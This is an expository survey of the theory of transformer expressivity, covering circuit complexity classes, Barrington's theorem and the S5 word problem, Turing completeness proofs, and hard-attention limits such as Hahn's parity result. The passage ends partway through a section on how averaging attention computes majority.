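# What transformers can compute: circuit complexity, Turing completeness and the limits of parallel computation

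## Circuits, parallel time and the transformer as a model of computation

A transformer is a neural network that converts a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) into a sequence of vectors and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and essentially all large language models now use it. Each layer processes every position at the same time. This makes training fast, but a calculation in one layer can use only results from the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before the network produces an output.

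Since 2019, theoretical computer scientists have tried to determine what this cap rules out. They study expressivity, the set of problems that a model can solve correctly on every input with some setting of its weights. Expressivity doesn't cover whether training would find those weights. The Chomsky hierarchy, an older way to classify problems, ranks them by the kind of grammar or automaton they require. It suits networks that read tokens one at a time and update a state after each. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that Boolean circuits are a better match for transformers, because both compute in a fixed number of wide parallel stages.

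In most of this literature, a problem is a yes-or-no question about a string of symbols of any length, and one model with fixed weights has to answer correctly at every length. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare it to a finite automaton, whose few states also have to serve for inputs of every length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) defend this convention in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, although real models do have a longest input, the context window. They argue that a maximum length would turn every problem into a finite table and erase most of the distinctions worth studying, and that the practical maximum keeps growing. They also cite an experiment in which transformers failed to learn whether a string holds an odd number of 1s, on strings of only 2 to 50 bits. That is suggestive at best, since suitable weights may exist even if training did not find them. An impossibility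 theorem of this kind shows that every fixed model gives a wrong answer at some length, but usually not at which length.

### Seven steps or three rounds

A string of five digits can describe any rearrangement of five objects in a row. The first digit gives the place to which the object in place 1 moves, the second digit does the same for place 2, and so on. For example, 21345 is a swap of the first two objects, and 23451 is a shift that moves the first four objects one place to the right and the last one to the front. If we apply these in the order swap, shift, swap, shift, shift, swap, shift, swap, which single rearrangement has the same effect as all eight steps?

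The obvious method keeps a running result. It combines the first two rearrangements, combines the outcome with the third, and arrives after seven steps. Someone with helpers can do better by working in pairs:

| Stage | Rearrangements on the table |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 23451, 21345, 23451, 23451, 21345, 23451, 21345 |
| After round 1 | 32451, 32451, 13452, 13452 |
| After round 2 | 42513, 14523 |
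| After round 3 | 24315 |

The tree still takes seven combinations (four, then two, then one), but it finishes in three rounds. For 1,024 rearrangements, working one at a time takes 1,023 steps, while the tree takes 10 rounds. For n items, the tree needs about log n rounds, with logarithms to base 2. It works because grouping does not affect the result, although order does. For example, swap then shift gives 32451, while shift then swap gives 13452.

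S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the S5 word problem is the task of combining a sequence of them. In the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether the whole sequence puts every object back where it started. The problem is trivial for a machine that reads one rearrangement at a time, because it only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements the objects are in.

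### Circuits and their cost

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Bits enter at the input wires, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and one gate delivers the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If each gate computes as soon as its inputs arrive, depth is the running time of the parallel computation, and size measures the amount of hardware.

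Fan-in is the number of wires that may enter a gate, and it matters when depth is limited. One gate with unlimited fan-in can compute the AND of eight bits, while two-input gates need a tree three levels deep. The S5 example can also be written as a circuit. Seven bits are enough to encode any of the 120 rearrangements, so a small circuit with 14 input bits can combine two of them. The size and depth of this small circuit don't depend on the length of the sequence. Arranging copies of it in a tree gives a circuit that combines n rearrangements in depth proportional to log n.

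A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem about strings of every length needs a circuit family: one circuit for length 1, another for length 2, and so on. Nothing so far requires these circuits to be related to one another, and this makes circuit families unrealistically powerful. Take a set of whole numbers that no program can decide, such as the code numbers of the programs that eventually halt. For each n in the set, let the nth circuit check that its input consists of n 1s. For every other n, let the circuit always output 0. Strobl and colleagues point out that this family has constant depth and tiny size, yet recognises a language that no algorithm can.

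Uniformity closes the loophole by requiring one simple procedure to generate the circuits for all lengths. Work on transformers uses two versions of this requirement. Under L-uniformity, the procedure runs in logarithmic memory. Under the stricter DLOGTIME-uniformity, it must answer questions such as "is gate 12 an AND gate, and does it feed gate 40?" in time proportional to log n. A transformer with fixed weights is similarly regular, since it applies the same layers at every length. The lecture slides *Theoretical Aspects of Transformers* describe it as a uniform algorithm for inputs of any length.

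### From AC0 to P

Complexity classes sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. Below, "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, and "polylogarithmic" means bounded by a fixed power of log n.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates of any fan-in | Adding two binary numbers |
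| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates, which output 1 when at least half their inputs are 1 | Sorting, multiplication, division |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Evaluating a formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs |
| L | A sequential machine with logarithmic memory besides its read-only input | Whether a path joins two points of an undirected graph |
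| NL | The same machine with the right to guess, where one lucky run is enough | Whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way arrows |
| NC | Circuits of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Computing the determinant of a matrix |
| P | A sequential machine in polynomial time | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit on a given input |

NC is also the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, so it is the usual way to formalise the idea that a problem parallelises well. It is the union of the levels NC1, NC2 and so on, where NCk allows circuits of depth O((log n)^k).

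With uniform circuits throughout, the classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P

NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can count n bits in logarithmic depth, and so can replace a majority gate. L contains NC1 because a machine can evaluate an NC1 circuit one path at a time, remembering only its current position, which takes about log n bits. NL contains L because a machine that is allowed to guess doesn't have to. NC contains NL because a circuit can solve the arrow problem in the table by repeated doubling. It starts with the pairs of points connected by one arrow, then computes which pairs are connected by at most two arrows, then four, then eight. About log n doublings cover every path, and each takes logarithmic depth. P contains NC because one machine can evaluate polynomially many gates in polynomial time.

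Only the AC0 inclusion is marked as strict, because Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof in 1984 that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute majority. Most researchers believe the other inclusions are strict too, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even the equality of TC0 and P as an open possibility. These questions all concern P and classes inside it, while the more famous question is whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time.

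### Completeness, and Barrington's theorem

When nobody can prove that two complexity classes are different, researchers can still look for problems that must separate them if they are. They do this with reductions. A reduction rewrites any instance of problem A as an instance of problem B with the same answer, so a solver for B also solves A. The rewriting must use few computational resources relative to the classes being compared, or it could solve A itself.

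A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. If TC0 contained an NC1-complete problem, it would contain all of NC1.

P-complete problems play this role for P, the class at the top of the chain. The standard example is evaluating a circuit on a given input. A polynomial-time computation can be unrolled into a circuit in which each level holds the contents of the machine's memory at one moment, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would give one for every problem in P. Strobl and colleagues list another P-complete problem, deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. An ordinary computer can solve these problems in polynomial time, but nobody has found a way to solve any of them in polylogarithmically many rounds with a polynomial number of processors. If such a method exists for one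 of them, then NC equals P.

The tree of rounds puts the S5 word problem in NC1, and in 1989 Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC1. Its completeness is surprising because it means that shuffling five objects can simulate any logarithmic-depth circuit.

The proof represents each bit as a rearrangement of five objects. "False" leaves everything in place, and "true" moves all five objects round a single cycle. A AND B becomes a list of four entries: A, B, the reverse of A, and the reverse of B. If A is false, its two entries do nothing and the two for B cancel; the same holds with A and B swapped. If both are true, suitably chosen cycles combine into another cycle through all five places, which counts as "true" at the next level. For example, with 23451 for A and 31524 for B, the four moves combine to give 35214. Appending the reverse of a bit's cycle negates the bit, because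 a true bit then leaves everything in place and a false one produces a cycle. AND and NOT together give every other gate. Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a list of polynomial length, about n² rearrangements.

Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. With four or fewer, nested combinations of this sort leave every object in place after a few levels, and the word problem is in TC0.

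Strobl and colleagues compare the problem to more natural tasks. One is interpreting phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation maps one person to another. Another is solving puzzles that test whether a language model can keep track of a changing situation. The problem has become the standard test of state tracking.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem as most papers in this field do. Its task lists the arrows of two separate chains in arbitrary order, names a starting point, and asks for the end of the chain containing that point. The paper reduces the S5 word problem to a question about paths in a graph, and that question to its own task. The example of eight rearrangements shows the idea behind such a reduction. It can be drawn as nine columns of five dots, one column for each moment,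 with each rearrangement supplying five arrows from one column to the next. The object that begins in place 1 then travels through places 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 1 and 2, and finding where it ends up means following a chain of arrows. A TC0 method for following chains would therefore give a TC0 method for the word problem. A transformer of fixed depth that answers at once, with numbers of realistic length, stays within TC0, so no such transformer solves the task at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

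### Parity, where counting is enough

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It is the word problem for permutations of two objects, where 1 means "swap them" and 0 means "leave them alone". For a machine that reads one symbol at a time, parity is about as easy as the S5 problem, though it requires tracking only two states instead of 120. For parallel computation the difference is large, because with two objects only the number of swaps matters, not their order.

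A TC0 circuit can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, by counting. For every k, it has a gate that outputs 1 when at least k of the input bits are 1. Each of these can be made from a majority gate by fixing some of its inputs to constants. The number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd k, the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0. Checking this condition takes only a constant number of further layers. The method fails without majority gates, and parity and majority are the classic examples of problems outside AC0.

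Counting also gives some information about the result with five objects. The running example has four swaps and four shifts, and each shift is equivalent to four swaps, so the total is 20 swaps. Because 20 is even, the result must be one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Counting swaps and shifts can't determine which of the 60 is the correct answer, 24315, because the same eight moves in another order generally give a different result.

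### Inside a transformer layer

The input stage gives the token at position i a vector xᵢ of d numbers. This vector is the sum of an embedding, which depends on the token, and a position encoding, which depends on i. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step works on each position separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, Q, K and V:

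- the query qᵢ = Q xᵢ, which encodes what position i is looking for;
- the key kⱼ = K xⱼ, which encodes what position j has on offer;
- the value vⱼ = V xⱼ, which is the content that position j passes on.

The match between a query and a key gives a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m, where m is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1:

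αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix, O, brings it back to length d, and the layer adds it to what was there before:

yᵢ = xᵢ + O (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ)

Real layers run several such attention heads side by side and add up their outputs. The feed-forward step follows, with learned matrices W₁ and W₂ and learned vectors b₁ and b₂:

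zᵢ = yᵢ + W₂ ReLU(W₁yᵢ + b₁) + b₂

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors zᵢ are the input to the next layer. After the last layer, a yes-or-no model converts the vector at one chosen position, typically the last, into a probability and accepts if that probability is at least one half. These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector that real models include and that can change what a model can express.

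A transformer can run the tree of rearrangements layer by layer. Suppose each of eight tokens names one rearrangement. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1, position 4 to position 3, and so on, and the feed-forward step combines each pair, acting as a lookup table. The second layer combines pairs of pairs, and after the third the last position holds the answer. Sixteen rearrangements take four layers, and a sequence of 128,000, the context window that Strobl and colleagues quote for GPT-4 Turbo, takes 17. Layers that merged more than two items at a time would lower these numbers, but the numbers would still grow with sequence length, so a model with a fixed number of layers can use this method only up to some length. Barrington's theorem gives reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the tree, since a constant-depth shortcut within TC0 would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

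### The resources that theorists vary

Theorems about "the transformer" are always about some particular version of it, and results that look contradictory often turn out to concern different versions.

Depth is the number of layers. Most theorems assume it stays constant as the input grows, as it does in a real model. Width covers the vector length d and the number of attention heads; Kolaitis and Sengupta multiply these two by the number of bits per number. Some constructions let the width, or even the weights, grow with n. Strobl and colleagues consider this a strong assumption because a different model would have to be trained for each maximum length.

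Precision is the number of bits in each number inside the model. Unlimited precision overstates what the model can compute, because a single number can then store an arbitrary amount of information. A constant number of bits makes the model too weak on long inputs, because a position that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. With eight bits after the binary point, that weight rounds to zero once n passes 512. The usual compromise is log precision, where the number of bits is proportional to log n. That is enough to write down a position or a count. For example, 17 bits can represent any position in a window of 128,000 tokens.

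Theorists often replace softmax attention with hard attention, which is easier to analyse. In one form, each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, with a fixed rule such as "leftmost" for breaking ties. In the other, it averages over all the positions that tie for the highest score. The distinction matters for parity because only averaging provides a way to count.

Masking determines which positions may attend to which. Encoders such as BERT, an early language model built for classification, let every position attend to every other. Decoders, the type behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, let a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Position encodings vary more in theory than in practice. Papers have used the position i itself, i/n, 1/i², sine and cosine waves, and the alternating signs of (−1)ⁱ. The choice can decide a result, because an encoding that alternates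 between +1 and −1 already marks each position as odd or even, so the transformer doesn't have to compute this.

The last resource is the number of tokens a decoder may generate before it answers. The decoder adds each new token to the input and runs the whole stack of layers again on the longer sequence. To combine the eight rearrangements, a decoder could write the running result after each combination, using seven tokens, and no single pass would have to combine more than two. Depth then no longer limits the number of dependent steps, and theorists state their results as a function of how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n.

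## The first Turing completeness proofs, 2019 to 2021

Before transformers, the standard networks for text were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, after each. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, is also sequential. It has a finite set of states and a head over one cell of an endless tape. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine the next state, the symbol to write in the cell, and whether the head moves one cell left or right. For every ordinary program, some Turing machine carries out the same computation. A class of networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, it contains a network that carries out the same computation.

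Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that RNNs are Turing complete, provided the hidden state can hold exact fractions of any length. Their networks store their whole memory in the digits of one number. For example, the bits 100110 become the base-4 fraction 0.311331.

Transformers dropped recurrence so that training could run in parallel. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, earlier networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, while the largest transformers have more than a trillion. But dropping recurrence also seemed to limit what transformers could compute. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) argued in *Universal Transformers* that a standard transformer with finite precision cannot be computationally universal, because the number of sequential operations it performs depends only on how many layers it has. They proposed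 a variant that repeats one block of layers as often as the input requires.

They also trained models to copy strings of 40 digits and tested them on strings of 400. The standard transformer got 53% of the characters and 3% of the whole strings right, while their variant got 91% and 35%. But an LSTM, a common type of RNN, got 45% and 9%, so an inability to perform universal computation can't fully explain the standard transformer's poor results.

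*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that the original transformer is Turing complete. The full construction appeared in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), by the same authors.

### One generated vector per machine step

For any Turing machine, the proof builds a transformer that simulates it step by step. The transformer uses the 2017 encoder–decoder design. The encoder processes the input, and the decoder generates vectors one at a time. Each decoder layer has an extra attention step that retrieves information from the encoder. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for every machine and input length. Only the size of the vectors depends on the machine.

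Each generated vector records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the last move. The tape itself appears nowhere, so the decoder has to reconstruct the relevant cell from the history of earlier steps. It produces the next vector as follows:

1. **Transition rule.** The feed-forward part of the first decoder layer has one unit for each pair of state and symbol. The unit adds 1 if the state matches and 1 if the symbol matches, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. Only the unit for the actual pair then equals 1, and a matrix converts it into the next state, the symbol to write and the move.
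2. **Head position.** The head starts in cell 0, so its position is the sum of all moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Attention computes averages rather than sums. The second layer gives every step the same score, and so obtains the average move, which is the head position divided by the number of moves.
3. **Last write.** The third layer finds the latest earlier step at which the head was on the same cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.
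4. **Choice of symbol.** A final feed-forward network selects the symbol now under the head. During the machine's first sweep over the input, this is the input symbol, which the first layer has fetched from the encoder. After that it is the result of the last-write lookup, or a blank if the head has never visited the cell.

The last-write lookup is the most delicate part. Let t be the step that the decoder is about to generate, and let c_t be the head's cell at that step. Each earlier step j, with head cell c_j, receives the score

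score(j) = −| (c_t − c_j) / (t(j + 1)) + 1 / (3t²(j + 1)²) |

The first fraction is zero exactly when the two cells are the same. The second is a tie-breaker that gets smaller as j grows, so the latest of several visits to the same cell scores highest. The denominators appear because the averaging layer supplies c_t/t and c_j/(j + 1) instead of the positions themselves. These have different denominators, so the query and the key in effect cross-multiply them to compare them.

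### A machine that adds one

Consider a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts on the blank cell to the left of the number and moves right until it reaches the blank after the last digit. It then moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it finds a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1. With four states and three symbols, the 2021 construction needs vectors of 31 numbers. On the input 01 the run looks like this:

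| Step | State | Head cell | Symbol read | Source of that symbol | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | blank | starting vector | blank | right |
| 1 | read | 1 | 0 | encoder | 0 | right |
| 2 | read | 2 | 1 | encoder | 1 | right |
| 3 | read | 3 | blank | first visit | blank | left |
| 4 | carry | 2 | 1 | written at step 2 | 0 | left |
| 5 | carry | 1 | 0 | written at step 1 | 1 | right |
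| 6 | done | 2 | 0 | written at step 4 | | |

The tape now holds 10, which is 2 in binary. To generate the vector for step 6, the decoder starts from the vector for step 5, which contains "carry", 0 and "left". The transition rule turns "carry" and 0 into the new state "done", the written symbol 1 and a move to the right. The six moves so far average 2/6, which puts the head on cell 2. The third layer then scores the earlier steps:

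| Earlier step | Head cell | Symbol written | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | −0.3426 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.0856 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.0010 |
| 3 | 3 | blank | −0.0411 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −0.0004 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.0280 |

The machine wrote to cell 2 twice, at steps 2 and 4. Step 4 has the higher score, so the decoder copies its 0 rather than the outdated 1. The new vector contains "done", 0 and "right", and generation stops because "done" is a final state.

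At step 3 the head reaches a cell for the first time, so no earlier step matches. The previous step then gets the best score. Because the head moves at every step, the previous step can never be a real match, so the network can take this result to mean that the cell is new and supply the blank symbol.

There are only 24 combinations of state, symbol and move here, plus the starting vector. The decoder's outputs therefore come from a small fixed set, like a language model's tokens.

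### What the assumptions contribute

The proof assumes exact rational numbers because it stores head positions and step numbers as fractions, and longer runs require finer ones. In the example, the right answer beats the outdated one by only 0.0007 after six steps. Pérez and colleagues show that a fixed number of bits is not enough. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position encodings, so adding them only enlarges the alphabet. Without usable position information, their transformer responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input. It gives the same output for aabb and aaabbb, although only the first has an even number of a's. But they also note that about log T bits are enough for a run of T steps.

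The proof uses hard attention that averages over ties. The averaging recovers the head position, while the last-write lookup needs all the weight on a single step. Softmax attention, applied to the six scores above, would give step 4 a weight of about 18% and step 2 nearly the same, so it would return a blend of symbols. Multiplying the scores by a large constant would concentrate the weight on the highest score, but the gaps between scores shrink as the run gets longer, so no constant works for every run. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes the same obstacle in later constructions. All the early proofs relied on hard attention, and *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention.

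The position encoding of step n contains n, 1/n and 1/n². The decoder uses n to fetch the nth input symbol from the encoder, 1/n to compare head positions, and 1/n² to break ties in favour of later steps. The attention score is minus the absolute value of the dot product of the query and key, rather than the dot product itself as in a standard transformer. Products closest to zero therefore score highest, which lets attention test whether two quantities are equal.

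Pérez and colleagues require that a Turing machine can compute the token embeddings, the position encodings and the test for a final state in polynomial time, so the real computation is not hidden in the set-up.

### Which components are necessary

The construction relies heavily on residual connections, which add the input of each attention or feed-forward step to its output. Pérez and colleagues left open whether a transformer needs them to be Turing complete. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal answered this question in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020), with the help of a shorter proof of Turing completeness. Their transformer simulates an RNN, so it is Turing complete by Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem. Each generated vector contains the RNN's hidden state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part computes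 the next hidden state. The simulation needs only one encoder layer and one decoder layer.

The transformer in the shorter proof is less like a real language model, though. Its hidden state stores the entire memory in the digits of exact fractions, so the vectors it generates no longer come from a finite set. A language model that passes only its chosen token to the next step could not transmit them.

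Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that a transformer is Turing complete without position encodings if masking reveals the input gradually, so that at step t the decoder can access only the first t symbols. The network tracks each symbol's share of the input revealed so far. After 011, the shares of 0 and 1 are 1/3 and 2/3, and when another 0 arrives they become 1/2 and 1/2. Only the newest symbol's share rises, so the network can identify that symbol. This proof uses ordinary dot-product scores.

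Three parts of the decoder are indispensable. The decoder can read the input only through its attention to the encoder, and it can combine the input with earlier results only in the feed-forward network. The third part is the residual connection around the attention to the encoder. Without that connection, hard attention over n input vectors can return at most 2ⁿ − 1 different averages, whatever the decoder has generated before. With a single input vector, it always returns the same average, so the decoder can't count upwards.

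A small trained model without the critical connection failed in this way. The task was to read a number and write the next five, and the model scored zero. For the input 42, it wrote 27 five times. It could still copy sentences, which requires only one lookup per word. The full model solved the number task almost perfectly, as did a version that instead lacked the residual connection around the decoder's self-attention.

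In German–English translation, removing the critical connection lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 32.9 to 24.1. Removing the theoretically dispensable one lowered it only to 30.6. Loss of expressivity may explain much of the larger drop but can't explain the smaller one. A component that adds nothing to what a model can express may still help it learn.

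### Passes and layers

The decoder must also generate one vector for every step of the machine, with no limit on the total, so it runs forever if the machine never halts. In the example, the decoder passes six times through the same three layers, and each pass advances the machine by one step. The theorem is therefore about a transformer that runs in a loop and reads its own output, and it doesn't establish what those layers can compute in a single pass.

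This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Dehghani and colleagues. Pérez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to precision, which is fixed in the earlier argument and unlimited in theirs. But their estimate of log T bits suggests that the loop matters more. Dehghani and colleagues counted the sequential operations in one pass, while the simulation runs three more layers in sequence for every vector it generates. Even at log precision, a transformer can run any polynomial-time algorithm if it is allowed to generate polynomially many vectors before it answers.

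*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) repeats the objection that even a transformer with chain of thought is not Turing complete, because a real model's context is finite. Strictly, no physical computer is Turing complete either, since none has an endless tape. But this construction is also unusually wasteful with memory. A physical computer can overwrite a cell, while the decoder has to keep the whole history in its context, because the last write to a cell may be arbitrarily far back. The example uses seven vectors for a tape of four cells, and running the machine on those four cells for a million steps would take a context of a million vectors.

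## Hard attention, parity and the class AC0, 2020 to 2024

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved the first limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. If every attention head attends only to its highest-scoring position, no transformer can compute parity at every input length, or decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The proof holds even with exact real numbers and arbitrary functions in place of the learned matrices.

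### Fixing a few inputs

Parity depends on every bit of the input. Hahn proved that, for any hard-attention transformer, one can fix 10% of the bits (or any other constant share) so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the input length n. On a long enough input, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong in one of the two cases.

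For example, a head might score every 1 above every 0 and break ties in favour of the leftmost position. If the first bit is fixed at 1, this head attends to position 1 whatever the other bits are. More generally, one can rank the positions by the highest score each could reach. Once a position holds its highest-scoring bit, the head cannot attend to any position ranked below it.

Every position has its own heads, each with its own ranking, but only a small share of the bits may be fixed. If many heads rank the same position highly, Hahn fixes that position directly. He then fixes a random selection of the remaining bits to random values. If each bit has a 10% chance of selection, each of a head's top k candidates has a 5% chance of being fixed to the value that scores highest for that head. The chance that this happens to none of the k is 0.95ᵏ, or about 0.6% for k = 100. Among a million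 heads, thousands would still fail. But each head shares candidates with only a bounded number of others, so for large enough k the Lovász local lemma guarantees that some choice of bits and values works for all heads at once.

After this step, each output of the first layer depends on a bounded number of bits. The same argument then removes the second layer, and so on up to the last.

The bound grows extremely fast, though. With H heads per position, each layer raises it from c to c(2ᶜkH + 1). For one head and k = 100, that gives 201 bits after one layer and about 6 × 10⁶⁴ after two, and the proof needs a larger k for the second layer. The bound therefore doesn't limit what transformers can do at realistic input lengths. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, a transformer with enough layers, enough heads or large enough weights can handle all shorter inputs correctly.

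The argument works only for problems that fixing a few inputs can't settle. Hard attention can check that a string contains only 1s, because a single 0 settles the answer. It can also check brackets with a maximum nesting depth D, because D + 1 opening brackets in a row break the limit. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives a hard-attention construction for this task with D + 1 layers. This may partly explain why transformers handle language well despite Hahn's theorem. Hahn points out that people also struggle with deeply nested sentences.

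### From attention heads to circuits

Hahn adapted his method from circuit complexity, where Furst, Saxe and Sipser had fixed inputs at random to prove that parity is outside AC0. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) that AC0 contains every problem that a transformer with unique hard attention (the kind that doesn't average over ties) can solve. Hahn's results for hard attention follow, because parity and bracket matching are both outside AC0.

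The proof converts the transformer into a circuit. Only a limited number of different vectors can occur on inputs of length n, even though an exact real number can have infinitely many digits. The initial vector at a position depends only on the token, the position and n, so those three facts are enough to describe it. In a layer with H heads, each position keeps its own vector and copies one vector per head, which makes the description H + 1 times as long. For a string of 999 bits and an end marker, the initial description takes 22 bits. With one head per layer, it grows to 44 bits after the first layer, 88 after the second and 176 after the third. For a fixed number of layers, the length of the description is proportional to log n.

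Descriptions this short keep the circuit small. Three levels of gates can compute any function of b bits using roughly b2ᵇ wires, with one gate for each input pattern that should produce a 1. If b is proportional to log n, then 2ᵇ is a power of n, and the size stays polynomial. The circuit computes all attention scores this way in parallel, then compares every pair. AND gates identify the leftmost position with the highest score, and a few more gates copy its description. The number of levels is the same for every n.

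These circuits need not be uniform. Hao and colleagues allow any position encoding, even one that lists which programs eventually halt.

### What unique hard attention can compute

Transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognize every language in AC0. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) showed this with approximate majority. Ajtai had constructed AC0 circuits that accept any string with at least two thirds 1s and reject any string with at most one third. For any such transformer, Hahn's method fixes a tenth of the input bits so that the output depends on only a constant number of the others. Once those are fixed too, the transformer gives the same answer whether the remaining bits are all 0 or all 1, while Ajtai's circuit rejects in the first case and accepts in the second.

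Barceló and colleagues also found that these transformers cover a large part of AC0. They describe this part with a logic whose formulas can express which symbol a position holds, which of two positions comes first, and whether a position has some property that depends only on its number and the input length. For example, one formula describes the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. It requires an a at every position in the first half and a b at every position in the second half. The logic covers every problem in AC0 that a finite automaton can solve.

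A formula in this logic may compare several positions, but a transformer stores its information separately at each one. The proof therefore translates the formula into linear temporal logic, in which every statement is true or false at a single position. The main operator is "φ until ψ", which means that φ holds from the current position until one where ψ holds. To evaluate it, a head must find the first position, from the current one onwards, where φ fails, and then check ψ there. The head can do this because the position encoding puts positions i and j at a distance of |2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ|. From position 3, position 4 is at distance 0.063 and position 5 at 0.094, and all later positions stay below 0.125, the distance to position 2. The head therefore finds the right position by excluding those where φ holds and picking the closest one left. But the encoding needs a number of bits proportional to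 n, far more than log precision allows.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, replaced this encoding with masking, so that a head may attend only to earlier positions or only to later ones, and never to the current one. Without any position encoding, such transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that one can build from single symbols with union, concatenation and complement, but without the "star" that stands for repetition in regular expressions. The set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because it consists of the non-empty strings of a's and b's that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The set of even-length strings of a's is not star-free, and neither is parity.

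The match is exact because the initial vectors now depend only on the tokens. A fixed number of copying steps can produce only finitely many different vectors, however long the input is. Each position therefore holds a constant number of true-or-false facts, which translate into temporal logic and back.

Yang and colleagues carry out the translation through a small programming language, B-RASP. One of their programs checks brackets nested at most two deep. In (())(()()), it first marks the three pairs of adjacent matching brackets, then checks that the unmarked brackets, ()(), alternate correctly. The program needs only a constant number of bits per position, which contradicts a theorem of Yao and colleagues that the precision must grow with log n. One of the Yao paper's authors acknowledged that a lemma in the proof was false.

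Small changes to the model change the class:

| Masked transformer with unique hard attention | What it recognises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding, no attention to own position | Star-free languages | Gets ab, abab, ababab, … |
| The same, but heads may attend to their own position | Star-free languages in which repeating a symbol makes no difference | Loses ab, abab, ababab, … |
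| Sine and cosine encodings with rational frequencies, no attention to own position | Regular languages in AC0 | Gains strings of an even number of a's |
| Any encoding with finitely many values, no attention to own position | Everything in the logic of Barceló and colleagues | Gains a's followed by equally many b's |

Barceló and colleagues had left open whether their logic captures everything that unique hard attention can do. The last row gives a positive answer for the masked version. Yang and colleagues also proved that when each position can attend only to earlier ones, every additional layer lets a transformer solve more problems. For example, deciding whether a string of a's, b's and c's contains k + 1 a's with no b between them takes k + 1 layers.

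Real transformers use softmax, so the relevance of these theorems depends on how closely trained models resemble hard attention. Yang and colleagues note that trained heads often concentrate on a few positions, and that trained transformers fail at parity, just as hard attention does. The second argument is weak because, in an experiment that Strobl and colleagues describe, transformers failed to learn parity but did learn majority, which unique hard attention can't compute either.

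### Why averaging escapes the bound

A transformer can compute majority with one attention head that averages over ties. If all positions get the same score and each position's value is its input bit, the head outputs the fraction of 1s, and the feed-forward layer compares this fraction with one half.

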